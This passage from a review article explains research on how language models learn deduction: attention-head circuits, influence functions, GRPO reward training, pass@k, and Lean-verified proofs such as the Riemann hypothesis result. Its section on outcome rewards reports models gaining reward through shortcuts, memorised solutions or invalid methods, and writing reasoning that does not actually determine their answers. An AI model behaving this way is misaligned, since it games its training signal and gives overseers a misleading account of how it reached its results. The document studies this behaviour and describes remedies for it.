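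The circuit becomes active mainly after the question appears, and then works back from the question to the rule and the facts. The model therefore derives what it needs for one answer rather than everything that follows from the premises, which would take far more computation.

It is less clear that the circuit uses the meaning of "or". It could choose "A" just by finding a variable that appears in the rule and is stated to be true. The tests on the 9-billion-parameter model used only "or", because the model was less accurate with "and". Gemma 2 27B had to solve both versions, and it has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Swapping one word for the other strongly affected its answers through these heads, which is better evidence that a model responds to the connective itself. Mistral 7B had the same four groups of heads as the Gemma models, although the details differed.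 The researchers take this as a sign that such components arise from ordinary training on text, since the models are unlikely to have trained on identical problems.

### Syllogisms and background knowledge

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a cruder circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model's early layers favour "B", repeating the first premise. Some attention heads detect that "B" has occurred twice, and a head in a later layer makes "B" less likely. Other heads then move information about the terms to the end of the prompt, and the prediction shifts to "C".

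This closely resembles the mechanism that Chan and colleagues criticise for also completing an invalid argument. Kim and colleagues used valid syllogisms, so their results do not rule out the same problem. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for every valid form they tested on which the model was at least 60% accurate, so it applies to more than one pattern. When they replaced the letters with real words, the circuit was still necessary, but heads that carry general knowledge also affected the answer, which may be an internal cause of content effects. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has transferable mechanisms for reasoning but not abstract logical operations.

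*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes mechanisms closer to such operations. Its interventions identified some attention heads that relate words to abstract variables, others that predict the next variable, and others that retrieve the word for that variable.

### Removing the circuit

In a longer deduction, a model must select a premise and a rule at every step. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the attention heads that select them while a model writes out its reasoning. They tested four models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters on problems whose facts were single letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the normal activity of one head raised the probability of the right rule by over 30 percentage points.

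Disabling the most important heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the share of correct reasoning steps to nearly zero in all four models. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage. On two existing logic benchmarks, models with the important heads disabled still wrote in the right format but reached wrong conclusions.

Nguyen and colleagues call these heads essential for deduction, but disabling all of them also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They call this drop slight in their introduction, but in their results they describe it as substantially larger than the drop from disabling random heads. The heads may do something that many tasks need, such as finding the relevant part of a prompt.

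A model can also lose a circuit for a task and still do the task by reasoning in writing. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that disabling three heads that respond to relations in Gemma 4 26B, which can process images as well as text, reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the model wrote out a chain of thought first, it was still right every time. We may therefore learn little about how a model reasons in writing from its circuit for direct answers.

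### Which documents influence an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The documents were a sample of the models' training data and contained 2.5 billion tokens in total.

Measuring a document's influence directly would mean training the model again without it. The researchers used an approximation called an influence function, which estimates how the probability of an answer would change if the document counted for slightly more in training. They divided the result by the amount of information in the answer, so that long and short answers were comparable:

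influence = (change in log p(answer)) / (−log p(answer))

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations, and the models wrote out their working. The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in the 500 most influential documents for that question.

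| Model | Factual questions with the answer in those documents | Reasoning questions with the answer in those documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Although the answers were missing from the most influential documents, the researchers found a step of the solution elsewhere in the sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

Documents that explain how to do a calculation mattered more. The larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that calculate a slope in code or give the formula for all 20 slope questions, and the smaller model's did for 16. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Each factual question depended mostly on a different set of documents, as did each control question that looked like a reasoning question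 but required no reasoning.

Code was unusually influential overall. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were among the most influential about ten times as often as expected from their share of the training data. Other sources of code were among them about twice as often as expected. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the right answers less likely, so more code would not necessarily help.

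The main uncertainty is that the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the influential documents were so clearly relevant, and because the models would probably not need rare documents to multiply small numbers. The calculation also treats attention as fixed and covers only the other main part of each layer. In *A Implies B*, attention heads performed most of the computation and those other parts contributed little. The two studies therefore examine largely different parts of a network, and a different kind of document could have shaped the attention heads.

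### Procedures and consistent facts

Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that demonstrations of a procedure may teach a model more about reasoning than facts that are merely consistent with each other. The experiments with invented families and with two copies of English suggest the same. These results are compatible with the hypothesis that logic is a learned regularity, since a formula that thousands of programs apply in the same way is also a regularity in text. However, Ruis and colleagues studied calculation, and documents about families or syllogisms might influence answers differently.

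A plausible reason demonstrations would work better is that each step in a worked solution follows from earlier lines of the same document. A model that has learned to find and combine those lines immediately predicts the next step better. The circuits in this section do this by copying information from premises in the prompt to the place where the conclusion belongs. If one document says that Ana is Ben's mother and another says that Ben is Ana's child, the model has no earlier line to use when predicting the second document. It would have to recall the first from its parameters, and a circuit for finding premises in a prompt doesn't help with that.

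## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

When a model learns by predicting text, its loss depends only on how much probability it gave to the words the author wrote, whether or not the author's solution was correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solution, and a program rewards it if the answer passes an automatic check. Developers use this method to train models that write out a long chain of thought, usually after the model has learned to predict text.

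The rewards could teach a model to reason, or just make it more likely to use what it had already learned from text. Researchers have tested these possibilities mainly on mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check.

### From predicted words to checked answers

Each round of training has four steps:

1. A program gives the model a problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes several solutions. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
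3. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, the checker runs the code on a set of tests.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable.

Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people would write, while reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a checker accepts. This difference matters for errors that follow a rule. Krestnikov's models did not learn to favour right solutions over most coherent false rules when both were equally common in the text. A checker would reward only the right solutions, unless its answer key followed the false rule, in which case it would teach that rule.

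A common method for the fourth step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in a 2024 paper called *DeepSeekMath* and later used it on a larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each solution with the model's other solutions to the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in the group. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Aᵢ is the solution's advantage. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

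Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the second is right. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The right solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other numbers of right solutions.

| Right solutions out of four | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
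|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | (none) |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on the convention for computing the standard deviation. Another common convention gives 1.5 and −0.5 when one solution is right. Either way, a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all four solutions fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

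GRPO also gives every token in a solution the same credit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely too.

### Measuring ability with many attempts

Much of the dispute about these rewards depends on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

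1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 28% chance of solving it within 16 attempts, 73% within 64 and about 99% within 256.

Suppose training raises this model's success rate from 2% to 60%. That is a big improvement for someone who wants one answer, but it hardly changes pass@256, which was already close to 100%. A large rise in pass@256 must come from problems that the model almost never solved before. Researchers therefore treat pass@k with a large k as a rough measure of what a model can do at all.

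The measure cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Given enough attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. "New ability" can therefore only mean solving problems that the model previously could not solve in a realistic number of attempts.

### Evidence that training selects existing solutions

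Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

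In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On a competition test, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it had at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The pattern was the same for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

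Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained models' solutions were to the base models. The solutions were about as predictable as the most predictable of the base models' own, which they took as further evidence that the base models already contained them. This evidence is weaker than the pass@k results because it comes from only two problems. The measure also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so a few decisive words that the base model would rarely produce could have little effect on it.

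Rare solutions are plausibly lost because they seldom appear in the model's attempts, and training makes the model rely even more on the approaches it already uses most. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no success about 85% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts on this basis that the losses will fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves.

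### What a few borrowed words can do

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which of a trained model's choices account for its improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised the model's first-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The researchers then had the base model write the solutions again. At each position, they compared its most probable token with the trained model's. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's token. The base model wrote everything else.

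| Who chooses the words | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, but the first word is always "Alright" | 13.2% |
| As above, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement, and the first word alone recovered 35%. The trained model usually begins with "Alright, I have this problem", and earlier work identified "Alright" as a cue from Qwen3's training data. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to write the better solutions that followed it. At least this part of the improvement supports the view that training selects an existing ability.

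The later choices contributed more than the first word, and they are harder to interpret. Solutions written with this help averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 borrowed tokens, each of which can change what the base model writes next. Zhang and colleagues examined successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary words, and only about 3% were openings or signs of reconsideration such as "Wait".

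In one of these solutions, the trained model added "Wait" just after the text reached a total of 809, and the solution continued with a check for double counting. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule reduced its success rate to 4.5%. The base model already knew how to check its work but did not reliably do so at the right moment. The researchers suggest that training may have made the model better at recognizing when its reasoning has gone wrong.

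With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which fits the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. Its lead over the base model alone could be due to chance, and the researchers say they have not shown that training creates new reasoning paths.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining models' internal activity. It attributes the improvement to changes in the models' outputs and reports that their internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same.

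### Problems that become solvable

Other researchers have changed the training to help models with problems that they could not solve before. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from the weakness in GRPO that a problem teaches nothing if every attempt fails. Their method repeats three stages:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which shows how difficult the problem is for that model.
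2. The researchers choose 20 problems, half of which the model solves only after many attempts and half of which it does not solve at all. They train it on a stronger model's solutions to them.
3. They apply ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, there were 538 cases across the five models in which a model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After training, the models solved the problem in 226 of these cases. The reverse happened in only 38 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

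The figures need some caution because the published success rates for one of the five models imply 53 initially unsolved problems, not the 86 counted. The other four models solved 173 of 452. Some starting scores are also oddly low. A model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 15.2% of the problems in one test on its first attempt, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model. If a length limit cut off its long solutions, part of the gain might come from learning to finish within the limit.

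A more basic complication is that the stronger model's solutions may have introduced methods that the trained models would never have found through rewards. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can raise pass@k at every k they tested. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), which also used guidance from a teacher model, reports that training a model on only 128 problems it had failed to solve improved its AIME pass@k at every k up to 256.

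Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, avoided this complication by using no teacher. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems and followed the test problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 fell and hid the gains.

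They attribute this to spending most of the training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average success on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

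Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. The model would have learned nothing from these problems under GRPO, but they gave each failure a reward of −1, which made the failed solutions less probable and alternatives more probable. After this training, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

This is better evidence that rewards alone can extend what a model solves, though the effect was small. The full version of their method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks, the change was at most 0.4 points. They also found that some of the apparent improvement from short training comes from putting answers in the expected format.

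Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@256 either. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on another benchmark from 73.6% to 55.4%. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the problems. All these models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show a limit on what the largest systems can learn.

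### Combining steps that a model already knows

A long deduction may consist entirely of familiar steps, so a model could gain a useful ability just by learning to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained with rewards on two separate mathematical skills often solved over 69% of problems that needed one of the skills, but usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy remained near zero in most settings.

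Training on combined problems works better than training on separate ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second one needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice with combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practicing only those skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

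A simple example is the game Countdown, in which a player combines numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 3, 5 and 2 with (3 + 5) × 2. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning on this task improved a model's results on problems with more numbers than it had practised on. The model could also build expressions with new structures. It learned expressions that split evenly into smaller calculations before it learned those with one long chain of operations, and some of the long chains remained difficult.

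Researchers disagree about whether a model needs to see combined problems before reinforcement learning starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that were first trained on worked examples of two-part problems then learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Without the two-part examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the models had mastered the individual parts. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The results may differ because the models had different chances of succeeding by accident at the start, and GRPO needs at least one success to reinforce.

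### Transfer from puzzles to mathematics

If rewarding a model for solving logic puzzles also improves its mathematics, the model has probably learned something more general than how to solve those puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on four kinds of grid puzzle, including Bridges, in which the player connects islands according to the numbers written on them. This training included no mathematics problems, although the model had already learned mathematics from its earlier training.

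The untrained model solved none of the test puzzles at the sizes used in training, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore first trained the model to imitate puzzle solutions by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model, keeping only those that passed the check. They then trained one version of the resulting model with ordinary rewards and another with a novelty bonus, which gave extra reward for correct solutions that the imitation-trained model was unlikely to produce.

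| Training on puzzles | Hard olympiad problems, pass@1 | Hard olympiad problems, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| Imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Imitation, then ordinary rewards | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

On the hard olympiad problems, pass@32 rose from 16% to 36%. Imitation accounts for 7 of these 20 points, and reinforcement with the novelty bonus accounts for the other 13. On AIME 2025, imitation accounts for 39 of the 43 points gained, so imitation's share of the gain depends on the test.

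The imitation stage makes it harder to say that puzzles taught the model mathematics. The puzzle solutions it imitated came from a model that DeepSeek had trained to reason about mathematics and programming, among other things, so they could pass on habits learned from mathematics, such as trying an idea and checking the result. Imitating puzzle solutions from a model without such training would be a useful comparison.

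Maniparambil and colleagues traced these habits with a classifier that labels each part of a solution, for example as a calculation, a check or a tentative idea. Before the puzzle training, the model's solutions to hard olympiad problems averaged 0.1 checks and almost no tentative ideas. After imitation, they averaged 4.0 checks and 2.0 tentative ideas. Training with ordinary rewards then increased the average length of the longest run of calculating and checking from 3.2 parts to 6.6. But it also reduced tentative ideas to 0.6, and the model almost stopped abandoning approaches that failed.

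The novelty bonus partly restored these habits, which may explain why it helped. But the evidence that it works better than ordinary rewards is limited. The test had only 100 hard problems, and both versions solved 20 of them. The version with the bonus solved another 16, and the version without it another nine. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The rise from 16% to 36% over the whole process is much less likely to be due to chance.

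Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained a model without an imitation stage on seven kinds of puzzle, including sudoku and puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. Most of the gain came from a set of Chinese examination questions, where accuracy rose by 14 points. On GSM8K and MATH, which each contain over a thousand problems, accuracy changed by less than one point. The training also rewarded correct intermediate steps, so the result does not show the effect of rewarding final answers alone.

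This smaller gain is closer to the modest improvement He and colleagues found on other logic benchmarks after training a model on LogicTree. Rewarding models on logic tasks can help with other kinds of reasoning, but the larger improvements have come when models imitated a stronger model.

### Right answers without useful reasoning

A checker that tests only the final answer does not test the reasoning behind it. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct and would earn the full reward even though the method is invalid. A model's answer could also be fixed before it writes out its reasoning, so that the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

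Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much models depend on what they write. They cut off the reasoning after each token and asked the model to answer immediately. If pₖ is the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens, and T is the length of the whole reasoning, then the causal importance of the reasoning is

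importance = (1/T) · Σ D(pₖ, p_T)

D measures how different two probabilities are, and it is zero when they are equal. If a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything and that probability never changes, the importance is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, the importance is about 0.27 (with D in bits).

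They also measured whether the reasoning was sufficient to reach an answer. They removed any statement of the final answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If the other model reached the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. This test is lenient because reasoning can pass even if it leaves out steps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix operations and small sudokus. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model's answer was often fixed before it wrote the reasoning. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

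To check whether the model needed its reasoning, the researchers trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well without reasoning. Where at least one measure was high, its accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher when it was trained with reasoning.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train the model on a few of a stronger model's explanations before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, using 64 explanations raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 by the end of training and also improved accuracy. The second was to add one of the two measures to the reward, which made the reasoning more causally important and more complete without reducing accuracy.

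These models are small and their tasks are short, and written reasoning can matter more when a problem is too long to solve in one step. Still, a right answer alone is poor evidence that a model followed the argument it wrote. A formal proof checker avoids part of this problem by verifying every step, but it doesn't show how the model found the proof.

### What the training still needs from text

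Reinforcement learning does not depend on the first premise of the argument from consistent text in the same way, because the rewards come from a checker instead of human authors. Training with a checker can teach a model to avoid a mistake even if most people make it. It can also settle a convention that text leaves open, which may partly explain why several thinking models are more likely to follow modern logic.

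The rewards also do not require the second premise, that the same facts recur in many phrasings. The model produces its own variety by solving each problem in several ways. It may still need earlier training on varied text to understand the problems.

The third and fourth premises have close counterparts here. In text prediction, a rule is worth learning if it predicts many sentences more efficiently than separate memories do, and with a checker, if it earns rewards on many problems. But a model can also earn rewards by memorising solutions or finding a shortcut, especially if it sees the same problems repeatedly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, success on the training problems kept rising from 69% to 77% after success on new problems had levelled off at about 72%, so better results on the training problems were no longer a sign of a more general rule.

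Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task. Models usually get that ability from text, including text written by other models. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's reasoning to a new kind of context only if the model's original training had included some of that context, though a small amount was enough.

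For the same reason, rewards are unlikely to remove the reversal curse. A model trained only on sentences that put Daphne Barrington's name before her film would almost always fail when asked who directed it, so GRPO would have almost nothing to reinforce. If one attempt succeeded by luck, the reward would strengthen that answer, but the model might still be unable to name the director of any other film.

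## Computer-checked proofs by current systems

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers. Current systems went much further in October and November 2026, when they proved several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, in a language that lets a computer check every step. Language models can therefore produce very long valid deductions, but how much of that validity comes from rules they have learned depends on how they found the proofs.

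### How Lean checks a step

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Each proof in Lean has a type, which is the statement it proves. Suppose `rule` proves that if x is the mother of y, then y is the child of x, and `fact` proves that Ana is Ben's mother. Then `rule Ana Ben fact` is a proof that Ben is Ana's child. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks this by comparing types. The rule requires a proof that Ana is Ben's mother, and `fact` has exactly that type. If `fact` proved only that Ana is Ben's aunt, the kernel would reject the step. A long proof has many such steps, each using axioms or earlier results. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the kernel accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found.

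The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people have to check that, as well as which statement the code proves. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spheres along with a Lean proof that disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the papers also state that there are infinitely many.

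### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. If true, this limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's model. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no conventional paper. The code has about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

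The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a further check, which found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

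On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines, which is 57 times shorter than the original. The compact version also passed all of Rubinstein's checks, so Lean's approval doesn't measure how economical a proof is. The original may have proved similar things many times, as one might expect from a process that only had to satisfy a checker, but we can't tell from the line counts alone.

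### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note describing the collaboration. Alpöge writes that he was trying to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a similar setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

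Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contributions. The proof builds on a method Stepanov used for a related problem. That method relies on multiplicity, which is roughly how many times over something equals zero. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain should have length √X. Alpöge says Claude made tens of contributions as surprising as this one.

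Commentators disagree about how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. The number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage (2026) suspects in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge's skill and his access to better models and more computing power both played a part.

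His guidance helps explain why the search went in the right direction, but not why hundreds of thousands of lemmas are valid. According to Maier, Alpöge acknowledges that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he did not publish it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, still leaves unproved thirteen of the hypotheses it needs. Most individual steps must therefore be valid because Claude wrote valid steps, because Lean rejected invalid ones, or both.

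It is unclear when Alpöge and Claude began using Lean. Alpöge writes that they "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the arguments came first, at least in outline. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. If they wrote all the code between 6 October and its release, they averaged about 18,000 theorems and lemmas a day. Nobody could write code that fast and have it compile without running Lean repeatedly, and each failure would have shown Claude what to fix. Lean therefore almost certainly rejected many of Claude's steps while they were writing the code, even if it did not help them find the main ideas.

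For an earlier and smaller result on the zeta function, the written argument more clearly came before the finished Lean proof. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and another mathematician examined the work while Claude and a third employee produced a Lean version. The paper (Claude, 2026) credits someone else with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

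### Local smoothing

In 1991, Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, that waves can focus very strongly but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is far weaker than at its peak. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models have now proved it in every dimension, which also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

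Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement, that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day. The proof's main new idea was an auxiliary equation that the model constructed. After consulting outside experts, OpenAI published the written proof and the Lean version on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

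The dates suggest that the model found this proof and Lean confirmed it afterwards, but they don't rule out the use of Lean on parts of the argument during the search. It is also unclear how much guidance the model had, because the company lists only "OpenAI" as the author, as Quanta Magazine notes.

Translating proofs into Lean has become much faster. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days to put the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, with limited human guidance. Mathematicians had supplied all the main ideas decades earlier, so this tested Claude's ability to fill in steps, with a checker to reject the wrong ones.

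### What a valid proof reveals about a model

Suppose a proof has 500 steps and a model gets each one right with probability a, independently of the others. If the model writes the whole proof without a checker, the proof is valid with probability a⁵⁰⁰. If Lean checks each step and the model retries each step until it passes, the model needs about 500/a attempts in total.

| Chance that a step is valid | Whole proof valid without a checker | Attempts needed with a checker |
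|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 0% | 1,000 |
| 90% | practically 0% | 556 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 505 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 501 |

With a checker, a model that gets half its steps wrong still finishes the proof in about twice as many attempts as a nearly perfect model, so the finished proof says almost nothing about the model's reliability. But a valid proof written without a checker is strong evidence that the model rarely makes an invalid step. A proof that a model wrote first and Lean checked later, as seems to be true of the local smoothing proof, is therefore better evidence for rules in the model than one it built with Lean's help.

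The calculation leaves out the choice of steps. A checker rejects invalid steps, but it does not show which valid ones lead to the theorem. Since infinitely many statements follow from any set of axioms, a model that chose valid steps at random would almost never reach the theorem. Claude's suggestion of √X was valuable because it was the right thing to try, and Lean could not have supplied it. Proofs this difficult therefore require a good sense of what to try next, which is a separate ability from knowing what follows from what.

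A model can also reject its own failures without Lean, by rereading its work. This is still evidence of learned logic, because the model has to recognise the mistake itself. But the published proof doesn't show how many attempts came before it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the 6 October release took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens. If a finished paper takes 30,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the model wrote between 30 and 700 times as much text as the paper needed.

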